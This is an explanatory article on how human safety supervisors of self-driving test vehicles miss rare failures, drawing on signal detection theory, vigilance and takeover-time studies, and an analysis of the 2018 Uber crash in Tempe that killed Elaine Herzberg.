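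Suppose each moment of driving gives the supervisor an impression of danger with strength *x*. The average of *x* is 0 for harmless moments and a higher value, *d′*, for failures. In both cases, *x* follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The value *d′* is the supervisor's sensitivity. The supervisor takes over whenever *x* exceeds a threshold, called the criterion. A higher criterion means fewer false alarms but more misses.

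An ideal observer, in this theory, sets the criterion so that errors cost as little as possible overall. An impression of strength *x* is *e*^(*d′x* − *d′*²/2) times as likely to come from a failure as from a harmless moment. Taking over is worthwhile once that ratio exceeds

*R* = harmless moments per failure × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

Solving for *x* gives

criterion = *d′*/2 + ln(*R*)/*d′*

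For example, an observer might have a sensitivity of 2 and treat both errors as equally bad. If half of all moments are failures, *R* is 1, its logarithm is 0, and the criterion is 1. The average failure lies one standard deviation above the criterion, so the observer catches 84% of failures and raises a false alarm at 16% of harmless moments.

If only 1% of moments are failures, *R* rises to 99 and the criterion rises to 3.3, well above the average failure. The observer then catches only about 10% of failures. Their eyesight and attention are as good as before, but when failures are this rare, even a moment that looks fairly alarming usually turns out to be harmless.

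Treating misses as worse than false alarms brings the criterion back down. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, *R* is 1 again and the observer catches 84% of the rare failures. The observer also raises a false alarm at 16% of harmless moments, or about 19 unnecessary takeovers for every failure caught, compared with one for every two caught when misses and false alarms are equally bad. When a company tells supervisors to wait so that engineers can see what the vehicle will do, it is treating false alarms as worse than before, and the theory predicts more misses.

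The results from the road clips fit this account well. When hazards became rare, false alarms fell from 8.6% to 1.4% and misses doubled, but sensitivity hardly changed (2.3 with common hazards and 2.5 with rare ones). If misses and false alarms were equally bad, an ideal observer with a sensitivity of 2.5 would miss about half of the hazards at 4% prevalence. The participants missed 40%, so they raised their criterion less than an ideal observer would.

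The formula can also produce the valley of degraded supervision. In the next illustration, only the frequency of failures changes. The sensitivity is still 2, and a miss always counts as 99 times as bad as a false alarm.

| Failures | Share of failures caught | Harmless moments with a false alarm | Missed failures per million moments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 moment in 2 | 99.95% | 90% | 240 |
| 1 moment in 100 | 84% | 16% | 1,600 |
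| 1 moment in 10,000 | 10% | 0.05% | 90 |

Between the first row and the second, failures become 50 times rarer, but the observer misses more than six times as many of them in total. The exponent *a* is about 1.5. In the first row, half of all moments are failures, so it makes sense to intervene at almost anything, and the observer misses almost no failures. The observer misses more in the second row without having become tired or complacent. By the third row, failures are so rare that total misses fall again, even though the observer catches very few.

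So the valley can appear without any human weakness, as long as the observer starts out missing almost no failures because they intervene constantly. This may be true of people supervising very immature systems. If missed failures and unnecessary interventions are weighted equally, the valley disappears in this example and missed failures fall at every step. Experiments so far don't show which case is closer to road testing, because they haven't tested people who start with a miss rate near zero.

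Higher stakes only partly offset people's tendency to miss rare targets. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, larger rewards for rare targets helped people find them faster and more accurately, but when reward and rarity had opposing effects, the effect of rarity was stronger. A supervisor's fear of a crash probably makes them somewhat readier to judge that the vehicle is failing, without cancelling out the expectation, formed over thousands of uneventful miles, that it won't fail.

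### Reliability and complacency

Unlike a supervisor who has raised their criterion, a complacent one may not look at the hazard at all. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* reports that both experts and novices become complacent, and that this is more likely with highly reliable systems. In one experiment, people caught more failures when the automation was less reliable, but even with quite unreliable automation they caught fewer than people who did the whole task by hand. Making a vehicle fail more often would therefore be a poor way to restore a supervisor's attention, as well as dangerous.

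Operators of systems that fail once in 10 million hours tend to underestimate the chance of an error and trust the system too much, according to *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*. No test vehicle is close to that reliable, but a supervisor's experience of a mature system may be much the same, because someone who has never seen a dangerous failure can't tell from memory whether the system fails once in 20 years or once in 200.

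Reliability and rarity of failure are hard to separate, because more reliable systems fail less often. Eye movements give some indication of how automation affects drivers' attention. Jalal Eddine and colleagues cite a study by Morando and colleagues in which drivers spent 76% of their time looking at the road when driving by hand and 64% with a partly automated system on. In their own experiment, 27 people drove a simulator for ten minutes in each mode, past ten roadside billboards. With the automation on, they looked at billboards more often and later recognised more of them, so their attention had moved to things that didn't matter for driving rather than shut down.

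Looking away from the road doesn't always make people worse at detecting hazards. In *Relationship Between Driver Eyes-Off-Road Interval and Hazard Detection Performance Under Automated Driving*, Glaser, Llaneras and colleagues (2016) gave people visual tasks of different lengths and then showed them a road scene. How long they had looked away made no difference to how often or how quickly they detected an imminent hazard. The researchers suggest that a hazard directly ahead captures attention automatically. That is reassuring if a car stops suddenly in front of the test vehicle, but less so if the test vehicle fails to slow for a red light, because nothing new appears in the road. The supervisor has to know what the vehicle should be doing and notice that it isn't. The participants also looked up before the hazard test began, whereas a supervisor who is reading a billboard during a failure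 may not.

### Why vigilance falls over time

There are several explanations for the vigilance decrement, and they point to different remedies. Giving supervisors something extra to do might help if the decrement comes from boredom, but would make it worse if it comes from overload.

Underload theories hold that monotony leads people to disengage and carry out the task mindlessly. In a common version, their attention also turns to thoughts unrelated to the task. *Vigilance Decrement and Passive Fatigue Caused by Monotony in Automated Driving*, from the Technical University of Munich, tested this during a simulated highway drive. According to Chong and Baldwin's (2021) summary in *The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue*, participants' pupils shrank (a sign of low arousal), they reported more mind-wandering by the end, and their reactions to sounds tended to slow.

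Overload theories hold that watching for rare signals is hard work that uses up mental resources faster than the brain can restore them. Greenlee and colleagues favour this view because their participants reported high workload and detected fewer dangerous cars when the task was more demanding. But this evidence only partly supports the theory, which predicts that extra demand will make detection fall faster over time. Extra demand lowered detection throughout the experiment but didn't clearly steepen the decline. The team suggests that 60 participants may have been too few to show a steeper decline.

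"Resources" is also a vague term. Chong and Baldwin point out that nobody has agreed on what these resources are, and that the brain's total energy use stays nearly constant whether a person is working on a task or resting. It is therefore unlikely that vigilance declines because the brain runs out of fuel after 15 minutes of watching.

Two newer accounts assume that mental capacity stays the same but people use it differently over time. Hemmerich and colleagues describe a resource-control theory, in which the mind wanders by default and the control that keeps it on task gradually weakens. In the opportunity-cost account, people unconsciously weigh the value of continuing against the value of doing something else. This would explain why rewards improve performance in vigilance tasks, though only briefly. The opportunity-cost account would also fit a supervisor who has watched carefully for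 hours without yet preventing anything.

Signal detection measures can help explain why vigilance falls. If people become worse at telling signals from non-signals, sensitivity should drop. If they have adjusted to how rarely signals occur, their criterion for reporting one should rise, and false alarms should fall along with detections. Greenlee and colleagues found both a drop in sensitivity and a rise in the criterion. Their method may account for part of the rise, because 10% of cars were dangerous during practice but only about 5% were in the main drive, and participants had to learn that signals were now rarer. According to Hemmerich and colleagues, recent studies have more consistently linked the vigilance decrement to a higher criterion and brief lapses of attention than to lower sensitivity. If this holds up, the time-on-task and prevalence effects partly share a cause, and a supervisor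 could detect fewer hazards as a shift goes on simply because they have relearned how rare hazards are.

Supervisors may be underloaded or overloaded, depending on the drive. One study that Hemmerich and colleagues cite found a clear decline under low and high mental load but none under moderate load, although this pattern hasn't always replicated. McWilliams and Ward note that people generally report low workload after monotonous automated highway driving, while Greenlee's participants, who had to judge a car every few seconds, reported high workload. The supervisors in Chinese cities seem closer to Greenlee's participants, since nearly all of them said that supervising took more attention than driving. A program that tests on both empty highways and crowded streets may need to give supervisors more to do on the highways and less on the streets.

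### Do the results apply to paid supervisors?

Some researchers doubt that the vigilance decrement matters much outside the laboratory. The psychologist Peter Hancock argues that experimenters create it by imposing tedious tasks on people who have no reason to care about them. Cabrall and colleagues (2016) reviewed experiments on driving vigilance and found that the tasks had little in common with those that produced the classic decrement. They concluded that it was still unclear what vigilance means in real driving. The decrement curve is also a group average, and Hemmerich and colleagues note that individuals rarely follow it closely. Some supervisors may stay vigilant for an hour, while others may become less attentive within ten minutes.

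Breast cancer screening is a useful comparison because screeners are trained, paid and aware that a miss could be fatal. One study found that mammogram readers' sensitivity did not decline with time on task, which Hemmerich and colleagues link to the high stakes. However, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that trained radiologists show the prevalence effect, missing more targets when targets are rare. Airport security officers show it too. In Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, a researcher estimates that breast screening misses 20% to 30% of cancers and that rarity may account for about half of those misses.

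This contrast suggests that professionalism protects people better against long shifts than against rarity. It is far from proof, because a radiologist can control the pace and look at an image again, while a supervisor can do neither. But a program that relies on motivated staff and frequent breaks may still have most of the rarity problem. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways of reducing this problem, and only one raised detection. That method used short bursts in which targets were common and people received feedback. The result is one argument for planted failures, although the bursts also increased false alarms.

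Neither the experiments described here nor Google's employee trial tested professional test supervisors. Supervisors have advantages over the participants because they know the vehicle, their own safety is at stake, and most failures last longer than a third of a second.

Supervisors also encounter failures far less often than participants in the road-clip experiment encountered hazards. The experiment's 1% condition had five hazards in a session of about half an hour, or one every six minutes. In the middle stage of the illustrative program, a supervisor encounters a dangerous failure about once every ten weeks. If the vehicle averages 30 miles per hour, that is one failure in 600,000 seconds of driving.

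Signal detection theory suggests that whether supervisors notice failures this rare depends on how obvious the failures are. As another illustration, if each second counts as one moment and a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, an ideal observer would catch about 1% of failures with a sensitivity of 2, as in the earlier examples, but 97% with a sensitivity of 6. The 1% is too pessimistic for real supervisors, who get several looks at a failure that unfolds over several seconds. A swerve towards a wall is probably so easy to recognise that its rarity hardly matters. But braking slightly too late for a cyclist looks much like the thousands of times the vehicle braked correctly, and by the time the difference is obvious there may be no time left to act.

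## How quickly people respond once a failure begins

A supervisor who looks up in time still has to stop the crash. The response has five steps:

1. See the hazard, such as a cyclist ahead.
2. Realise that the vehicle will not handle it.
3. Decide whether to brake, steer or do both.
4. Move a foot to the pedal or a hand to the wheel.
5. Control the vehicle until the danger has passed.

The steps can overlap, since a supervisor may hold a foot over the brake while still deciding whether to press it. Someone driving by hand hardly needs the second step, because nobody else will brake.

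An alarm also removes most of the second step, because the supervisor already knows that the vehicle needs help, even if the reason isn't clear yet. In a silent failure, the only sign is often that something hasn't happened, such as the vehicle not slowing down.

The second step takes longer still when the failure is unfamiliar. If the vehicle has always braked for cyclists, a supervisor who sees it approach another may assume it is about to brake. The supervisor can't tell by watching the cyclist whether the vehicle will brake, because that depends on the software.

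### A time budget at 40 mph

How much delay a supervisor can afford depends on speed and braking. In this illustrative example, a test vehicle travels at 40 mph (17.9 metres per second) towards a stationary obstacle. The distance it needs to stop is

stopping distance = speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration)

If the vehicle normally brakes at a comfortable 3 m/s², it must start braking 53 metres from the obstacle. If it doesn't, a supervisor who can brake at 7 m/s² needs 23 metres to stop. The vehicle covers the 30 metres in between in 1.7 seconds. In that time the supervisor must realise that the vehicle isn't going to brake, decide what to do, and press the pedal hard.

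| Time from the missed braking point to full braking | Result |
|---|---|
| 1.0 second | Stops about 13 metres short |
| 1.7 seconds | Stops just in time |
| 2.0 seconds | Hits the obstacle at about 9 m/s (19 mph) |
| 2.5 seconds | Hits it at about 14 m/s (32 mph) |
| 3.0 seconds | Hits it at the full 40 mph, before braking |

A supervisor who is 0.3 seconds late removes about three-quarters of the vehicle's energy before impact, but one who is 0.8 seconds late removes less than 40%.

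For other speeds and braking habits, the budget is

time budget = (speed ÷ 2) × (1/normal deceleration − 1/emergency deceleration)

A vehicle that usually brakes more gently, at 2 m/s², would start braking earlier and give the supervisor 3.2 seconds to respond. On a wet road where the supervisor can brake at only 4 m/s², the original budget shrinks to 0.7 seconds. The budget is also shorter at lower speeds. At 25 mph it is only 1.1 seconds, because the vehicle normally gets much closer before it brakes.

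These figures assume that the supervisor knows exactly where braking should start. If the vehicle sometimes brakes half a second later than usual, a supervisor who waits to be sure it has failed has only 1.2 of the original 1.7 seconds left. Steering around the obstacle can still work when it is too late to brake, but only if there is a clear lane to steer into.

*Considering human/machine interactions*, by Bloomfield, Fletcher and Khlaaf, cites a finding that drivers can comfortably handle an announced takeover with a buffer of 8 to 10 seconds. That is at least 4.7 times the time available in this example.

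### Crashing with eyes on the road

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) tested what people do when they suddenly have to intervene in a very reliable automated car. The team ran three experiments on a test track in Sweden with 106 Volvo employees, none of whom worked as test drivers or on automated driving. Each participant supervised a car that steered itself and kept its distance from the car ahead at up to 70 km/h (43 mph). It drove almost perfectly for about 30 minutes. Then the car ahead swerved around a stationary inflatable dummy car or a full garbage bag, about three seconds before the participant's car would reach it.

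As they came through a bend, participants could also glimpse the object more than ten seconds ahead, before the car in front hid it again. In the second and third experiments, their own car did not brake or warn them.

| Experiment | People | Preparation | Reminders | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | Short, general instructions | None | None, because the car braked by itself |
| 2 | 16 | Two-page manual on the car's limits and the driver's duty to supervise | To watch the road | 5 (31%) |
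| 3, without a hands-on-wheel rule | 30 | Half an hour of classroom training, with videos | To watch the road | 7 (23%) |
| 3, with a hands-on-wheel rule | 30 | The same training | To watch the road and hold the wheel | 9 (30%) |

In total, 21 of the 76 people whose car did not brake for the object hit it, or 28%.

In the first experiment, which gave no reminders, 11 of the 30 participants looked away from the car's path or closed their eyes for more than eight seconds at a stretch, and one stared at the centre of the steering wheel for nearly 40 seconds. One participant was asleep, and only six steered around the dummy car, five of them after the automatic braking had begun.

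In the second experiment, a reminder message appeared when a participant looked away for too long. Nobody looked away for more than eight seconds, and nobody reported extreme sleepiness. The reminders therefore worked as intended, but nearly a third of the participants still drove into the bag.

The classroom training for the third experiment was more explicit, telling participants that the car did not detect objects on the road and showing a video of a driver having to brake or steer around one. Sixteen of the 60 participants still crashed. Eleven of them said they had realised too late that they needed to act, and three others said they had trusted the car or felt that it was in control. One participant in the second experiment had almost steered but held back "because I thought the car would steer away from the bag".

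Victor and colleagues conclude that avoiding a hazard requires people both to look at it and to expect that they will need to act. Half an hour of smooth driving seems to have influenced participants more than the information about the car's limits in the manual and training. Those who crashed rated their trust in the car to handle the situation at 6.2 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.8 for those who avoided the object.

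A lack of time can't fully explain the result. Halfway through the second experiment, the car drifted into the next lane and, if nobody intervened, returned on its own after 8 to 18 seconds. Six of the 16 participants did not intervene. The drift clearly showed participants that the car made mistakes, yet five of them crashed into the bag 15 minutes later. Either they had regained their trust by then, or seeing one kind of failure had not prepared them for another.

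Visual attention still mattered. In the third experiment, 38% of those who crashed had glanced away in the last five seconds, compared with 7% of those who did not crash. They were looking at the object by the end, but some of them may first have had to catch up on what they had missed.

The 28% is not an estimate of how often professional supervisors miss failures. Participants knew they were in a study, a backup driver was in the car, and some said afterwards that hitting the object probably wouldn't have been dangerous. This may have made them more willing to wait before intervening. But they had watched the car drive well for only half an hour, while a professional may have watched for months. The experiments also had no group driving by hand, so they don't show how many people would have hit the object without automation.

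### Where the delay arises

In *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) went back to the videos of the 76 drivers and timed each visible step of their responses. They compared the 46 who reported high trust in the car with the 26 who reported low trust.

| Median time before reaching the object | High trust | Low trust |
|---|---|---|
| Visible surprise | 7.6 seconds | 7.3 seconds |
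| Hands on the wheel, if not already there | 1.2 seconds | 2.4 seconds |
| Start of steering | 1.1 seconds | 1.9 seconds |

Both groups showed surprise at about the same time, but the high-trust group acted later and had all 21 crashes. Of the people who crashed, about a third never touched the wheel, about half never began to steer, and none braked.

Most people who avoided the object did so by steering. At 70 km/h, a car that brakes at 7 m/s² needs 27 metres to stop, but the typical high-trust driver began to steer only 21 metres from the object, too late to stop by braking alone. Drivers could safely swerve into the next lane because the track had no other traffic, but a supervisor on a city street can't count on a clear lane.

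Participants in the third experiment showed surprise two seconds earlier for the dummy car than for the smaller bag, but they did not steer significantly earlier. Noticing a hazard sooner helps little if the person spends the extra time waiting for the car to respond.

Pipkorn and colleagues note that participants rated their trust after the event, so those who had just hit something may have reported more trust to explain why they had waited. But a separate analysis they cite, by Gustavsson and colleagues, found that 95% of those who crashed said they had expected the car to act. Another, by Tivesten and colleagues, found warning signs during the half hour before the object appeared. The most common, seen in 70% of those who crashed, was looking at the road too little. Others responded slowly to reminders or fixed their gaze unusually narrowly on the road ahead.

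Other experiments also suggest that much of the delay comes after people have seen the hazard. In the simulator study *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, people made their first relevant manoeuvre later, and with less time left before a collision, when a Level 2 system was on. They showed little sign of being slower to look at the hazard, and the one significant difference in when they first looked may have been due to chance.

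Pipkorn and colleagues also describe work by Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues on adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the vehicle in front. When the system failed without warning and the vehicle in front braked, its users braked later than people with ordinary cruise control, which doesn't respond to traffic. The vehicle ahead appears to grow as a car gets closer, and people whose system normally brakes for them have learned to accept more of this growth before they act. This explains how a watchful supervisor could still be late, since each time the vehicle brakes correctly, the supervisor learns that it is normal to get that close to an obstacle.

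### What a warning changes

*The automation effect* (Pipkorn, 2020) compares the crashes without a warning to another test-track experiment, in which the car asked drivers to take over shortly before a hazard came into view. All the drivers took over and none crashed. They also drove much as they did after a period of manual driving. The two experiments differed in other ways, including shorter periods of automated driving (15 minutes or less) in the second, so the warning may not fully explain the better outcome.

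*Automation Aftereffects* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2022) notes that earlier simulator studies found later responses and more aggressive avoidance manoeuvres after automated driving. Pipkorn's thesis suggests that her results differed most likely because of timing. Her drivers had taken back the wheel before they could see the hazard, so they were already driving manually when it came into view. A test supervisor gets this benefit only if the system detects early enough that it is going to fail.

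Takeover warnings can come too late to help. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* reports an average reaction time of about 2.7 seconds to a takeover request, but the two cars tested in the study issued the request only about half a second before leaving their lane. A supervisor who relied on such a warning would be no better off than if the system had failed silently.

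The evidence for warnings is also mixed. In the simulation study *Under pressure*, nine drivers took back control after an explicit failure and six after a silent one, a difference that could be due to chance. The drivers had been given a word-search puzzle to do, so they were more like passengers than supervisors.

### Moving and controlling the vehicle

The position of supervisors' hands and feet affects how quickly they respond once they have decided to act. *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* describes a simulator study in which 32 people used a Level 2 system until it reached its limits in a bend. They took between 1.18 and 1.74 seconds to steer, partly because they first had to put their hands on the wheel. All 32 crossed into the oncoming lane.

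Holding the wheel shortens only the fourth step, so this need not conflict with Victor and colleagues' finding that a hands-on-wheel rule did not reduce crashes. It helps in a bend, where a person can feel the car going wrong and has to correct the steering at once, but does little for someone who is waiting for the car to avoid a garbage bag. Pipkorn and colleagues cite an experiment by Llaneras and colleagues in which requiring people who ignored reminders to hold the wheel helped them correct a lane drift that came without a warning.

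Victor and colleagues' comparison was also small, with 30 people in each group. A rough calculation gives a range from about 16 percentage points fewer crashes with the rule to 29 points more, so it would be a mistake to tell supervisors that their hands don't matter.

Supervisors who take over promptly can still fail to respond correctly. In *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction*, 25 of 32 participants failed to override false emergency braking with the accelerator, although half of all participants had read instructions like those in a car manual. In *What Happens When Autonomous Vehicle Technology Fails?*, the automation failed and warned drivers with a sound and a visual signal. More than three-quarters of the drivers accelerated and steered instead of braking, and a third of those who did so believed afterwards that they had braked. A program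 that asks supervisors what they did in an emergency should therefore compare their answers with the vehicle's recordings.

### Response times in California's reports

California once required test programs to report how quickly supervisors took over. Only the reports from 2015 to 2017 include these times, and studies of them found averages of 0.83 to 0.87 seconds, according to *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (Song, Chitturi and Noyce, 2021). One of those studies, *Automated Vehicle Disengagement Reaction Time Compared to Human Brake Reaction Time* (2019), found an average between the brake reaction times for cars (1.13 seconds) and motorcycles (0.60 seconds).

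*Autonomous Vehicles* (Dixit, Chand and Nair, 2016) gives the most detailed figures, drawn from tests between September 2014 and November 2015. Only Google and Mercedes-Benz reported response times precise enough to use, since other companies wrote things like "less than one second".

| After a system failure | Google | Mercedes-Benz |
|---|---|---|
| Takeovers with a recorded time | 165 | 487 |
| Average time | 0.83 seconds | 0.84 seconds |
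| Standard deviation | 0.53 seconds | 0.90 seconds |

The standard deviations matter as much as the averages. Takeover times cannot be negative, so a standard deviation of 0.90 seconds around an average of 0.84 means that a minority of takeovers took much longer, and these are the most likely to exceed a short time budget.

Dixit and colleagues also found that reaction times rose as each company accumulated automated miles. They attribute this to growing trust, but the correlations between miles and reaction time were weak, at 0.12 for Mercedes-Benz and 0.16 for Google. Accumulated miles therefore account for only about 1.5% and 2.6% of the variation in reaction times. The miles are also company totals, so new supervisors, different routes or a change in the kinds of failure could have produced the same trend without any individual becoming slower.

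Comparing Mercedes-Benz and Google, however, suggests that the rarity of disengagements made very little difference to how quickly supervisors responded once they had received an alert. Mercedes-Benz had 980 disengagements per 1,000 miles and Google about 1.1, yet their supervisors took over equally fast on average. This assumes that the companies measured the times in the same way, which they may not have.

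Rarity could still be harmful when a failure is silent. California defined reaction time as the period from when the test driver "was alerted of the technology failure" to when they took manual control. This measure left out most of the second step, where Victor and colleagues' participants lost so much time, because it began only after the system had detected its own failure and alerted the supervisor. It also had no starting point when a supervisor noticed a problem unaided.

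The time to take control also does not necessarily include the time to brake hard. Even if it did, a supervisor who needed 0.83 seconds to take control after realising that something was wrong would have about 0.87 seconds of the 1.7-second budget at 40 mph to notice that the vehicle wasn't braking. A vehicle braking normally at 3 m/s² would slow by only about 6 mph in that time, so the supervisor would have to recognise the failure from the absence of that small drop in speed.

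## How supervision failed in the 2018 Tempe crash

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Marc Green's *Death By Uber 1* identifies her as the first pedestrian to die in a collision with a self-driving vehicle. The vehicle was a Volvo SUV with an automated driving system that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was developing. Its supervisor, Rafaela Vasquez, was alone on board.

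The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), is the main source for the details below and draws on the vehicle's data and footage from a camera facing the supervisor.

### The last six seconds

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Automated driving system | Supervisor |
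|---|---|---|---|
| About 6 | 44 | | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Radar detects Herzberg; classified as a vehicle, not in the Volvo's path | Looking down |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object, stationary | Looking down |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle, stationary | Looking down |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle, travelling along the next lane | Looking down |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and unknown object | Looking down |
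| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle, stationary, then travelling along the next lane | Looking down |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object, partly in the Volvo's lane; plans to steer around it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle, fully in the Volvo's path; withholds braking for one second | Looking down |
| About 1 | 43 | | Looks up at the road |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Sounds an alert and starts to slow gradually | Looking at the road |
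| 0.02 | 39 | Switches off when the supervisor steers | Turns the wheel to the left |
| 0.7 after impact | 37 | | Brakes |

The sensors detected Herzberg early, but the software never recognised her as a pedestrian crossing the road. Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. It could have predicted her path from her movement if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian. But each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. It predicted that an unknown object would stay still and that a vehicle or bicycle in the next lane would continue in that lane.

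The software determined that the pedestrian was in the Volvo's path only 1.2 seconds before impact. Because Uber's engineers worried about false alarms, the system waited one second to check the hazard whenever a situation called for braking harder than 7 m/s² or for a very abrupt increase in braking. It gave no alert when this delay began. If its hardest permitted braking could no longer prevent the collision when the delay ended, the system sounded an alert and slowed the vehicle only gently. Uber relied on the supervisor to intervene, but a supervisor who waited for the alert had only 0.2 seconds to act.

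Removing the one-second delay alone would not have prevented the crash. By a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, a vehicle that started braking 1.2 seconds before impact, within Uber's limit on how abruptly braking could increase, would still have hit Herzberg at 30 to 35 mph. The more serious error came in the preceding four seconds, when the software was tracking her but failed to predict that she would enter the lane, and gave the supervisor no sign of this failure.

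### Whether an attentive supervisor could have stopped

The dashcam video made the road look darker than it was. In it, Herzberg emerges from the dark about two seconds before impact. After seeing it, Tempe's police chief cautiously suggested that neither a human nor an automated driver could have avoided the crash, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Video of Uber Self-Driving Car’s Fatal Crash Raises More Questions*. NTSB investigators who visited at the same time of night could see much further than the video shows, and Phoenix New Times (2019) reported that a police lighting study found the street bright enough to see her long before the impact.

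The Volvo came out of a curve only 3.9 seconds before impact, when it was 243 feet from Herzberg, so even an attentive supervisor might not have looked towards her before then. The NTSB calculated that a supervisor who braked fully within 1.9 seconds of leaving the curve could have stopped in time, and put the total time available at 2 to 4 seconds. The lower figure looks cautious, because at the braking rate that police measured on that road, the Volvo needed about 70 feet to stop from 44 mph, which would have left about 2.6 seconds to respond.

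Green, by contrast, concludes in *Death By Uber 4* that Vasquez's looking away had no effect on the outcome. He argues that very few supervisors would have avoided Herzberg even with their eyes on the road, because she wore dark clothes and crossed at an unexpected place, and because supervising a reliable vehicle slows people's reactions.

The best evidence for this view is a simulator experiment by Merat and Jamson, described in Green's *Death By Uber 3*. Another vehicle appeared from the left three seconds before entering the participant's lane. People driving by hand responded in about 0.9 seconds, while people supervising automation took about 2.4 seconds. In Tempe, an attentive supervisor who responded 2.4 seconds after the end of the curve would have been too late by the NTSB's figure but just in time by the distance calculation.

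But "no effect" goes too far. A supervisor who applied full braking half a second too late would have hit Herzberg at about 29 mph instead of 39, with about 45% less energy. Green himself writes elsewhere that the chance of avoiding her was very low but would have been higher if Vasquez had been looking ahead. Still, some people in the Swedish test-track experiments crashed while looking straight at the object. An attentive supervisor would probably have avoided Herzberg or at least slowed down a lot, but Uber could not have relied on that.

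### Uber's decisions and the warnings it had

**Removing the second person.** Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each test vehicle. One watched the road from the driver's seat while the other used a laptop to check the vehicle's path and record unusual events. Uber then installed a tablet that made recording easier and gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more vehicles. The NTSB found that this removed a safeguard and increased the remaining person's workload, since they now sometimes had to look away from the road to use the tablet. (How much a second person helps is a question for crew design.)

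Rising damage to Uber's test vehicles was a warning before the crash. On 13 March, five days before it, Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's testing operations, emailed executives and lawyers that "a car was damaged nearly every other day in February", according to SiliconANGLE's *Email reveals Uber execs were aware of safety issues before fatal crash* (2018). The Drive's *Uber Ignored Multiple Warnings Ahead of Fatal Self-Driving Car Crash, Report Says* reports that he proposed a smaller fleet, more than one backup driver per vehicle, and letting junior staff halt testing. Executives reportedly ignored the email. Five days would have been very little time to reorganise a fleet, but managers could have seen the damage in February.

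The crash records that Uber gave investigators look less alarming. They list 37 other crashes and incidents in automated mode between September 2016 and March 2018. In 33, another vehicle hit the test vehicle, and in two, a passer-by vandalised it. In another, the test vehicle hit a bent bollard that stuck out into its lane. In the last, the supervisor swerved away from an oncoming vehicle and hit a parked car. Miller may have counted damage from manual driving or minor scrapes that these records left out. A manager who looked only at these records could have missed the trend that worried Miller.

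Vasquez was on her second lap of an 11.2-mile loop that evening. She had driven it in automated mode about 73 times, and Uber's fleet had covered it about 50,000 times. Green cites research from 2007 onwards showing that drivers quickly stop noticing information on a familiar road, so Uber could have expected the same of its supervisors.

The route also had a hazard that Uber knew about, pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks. Supervisors told the NTSB that they routinely encountered them, and Uber's training included motorised dummies that crossed this way. But Uber had not designed its software to account for such pedestrians, so safety depended more on the supervisors' attention, on a route where they had little reason to expect anything new.

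The Volvo came with its own collision warning and automatic braking, which could detect pedestrians. Both were off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo and Uber considered their systems incompatible because the radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands.

Uber's engineers made the vehicle wait one second before emergency braking because they expected false alarms, so they already knew they couldn't rely on it in an emergency. Uber nevertheless disabled the independent system that might have compensated.

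Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk across the road. Its automatic braking avoided her in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. These simulations assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo has a stake in the result. But the British organisation Thatcham Research restaged the crash on a closed course with a dummy and a standard Volvo, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly.

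In Volvo's simulation, the collision warning sounded 2.5 seconds before impact. That would have alerted Vasquez to an otherwise silent failure, but perhaps too late, since she had taken three seconds to take control after an alert earlier in the drive. She might have reacted faster to an urgent collision warning, but the automatic braking did not depend on her reaction.

Uber filmed each supervisor but rarely checked the recordings, and usually did so only after someone reported a possible violation. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 supervisors breaking its phone rule. It dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. Because Uber checked so rarely, more supervisors probably broke the rule without being caught.

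The NTSB found no evidence that anyone at Uber had reviewed Vasquez's footage before the crash. No colleague had reported her either, but once supervisors worked alone, none was in the vehicle to observe her. In late 2017 she had received an award for professionalism, collaboration and initiative. Her personnel record therefore contained no sign of a problem that the footage could have shown. On the night of the crash, she looked down for 34% of the time the vehicle was moving. A reviewer who checked ten random moments from that drive would have had about a 98% chance of seeing her look down at least once.

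Public warnings also preceded the crash. In 2017 the NTSB published its findings on a fatal crash in Williston, Florida, in which the driver had relied too much on a Level 2 system. It recommended that carmakers detect when drivers stop paying attention and alert them. In 2015 Waymo had described how its employees behaved in the commuting trial.

### What the crash can show about vigilance

The vehicle had been on public roads for about 39 minutes when it hit Herzberg. The 19 minutes in automated mode given in the NTSB's summary count only from the last time Vasquez switched the system on. Her account had been streaming a television show since 9:16 p.m., before the vehicle left Uber's garage, and was still streaming at the time of the crash. On the previous lap, on the same stretch of road where Herzberg died, Vasquez had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break. She looked down 23 times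 in the last three minutes before the crash.

The crash is poor evidence for the vigilance decrement because the operator's show was already playing when the drive began, although her attention may have got worse as it went on. It is also a poor example of the prevalence effect, because she was hardly looking for hazards.

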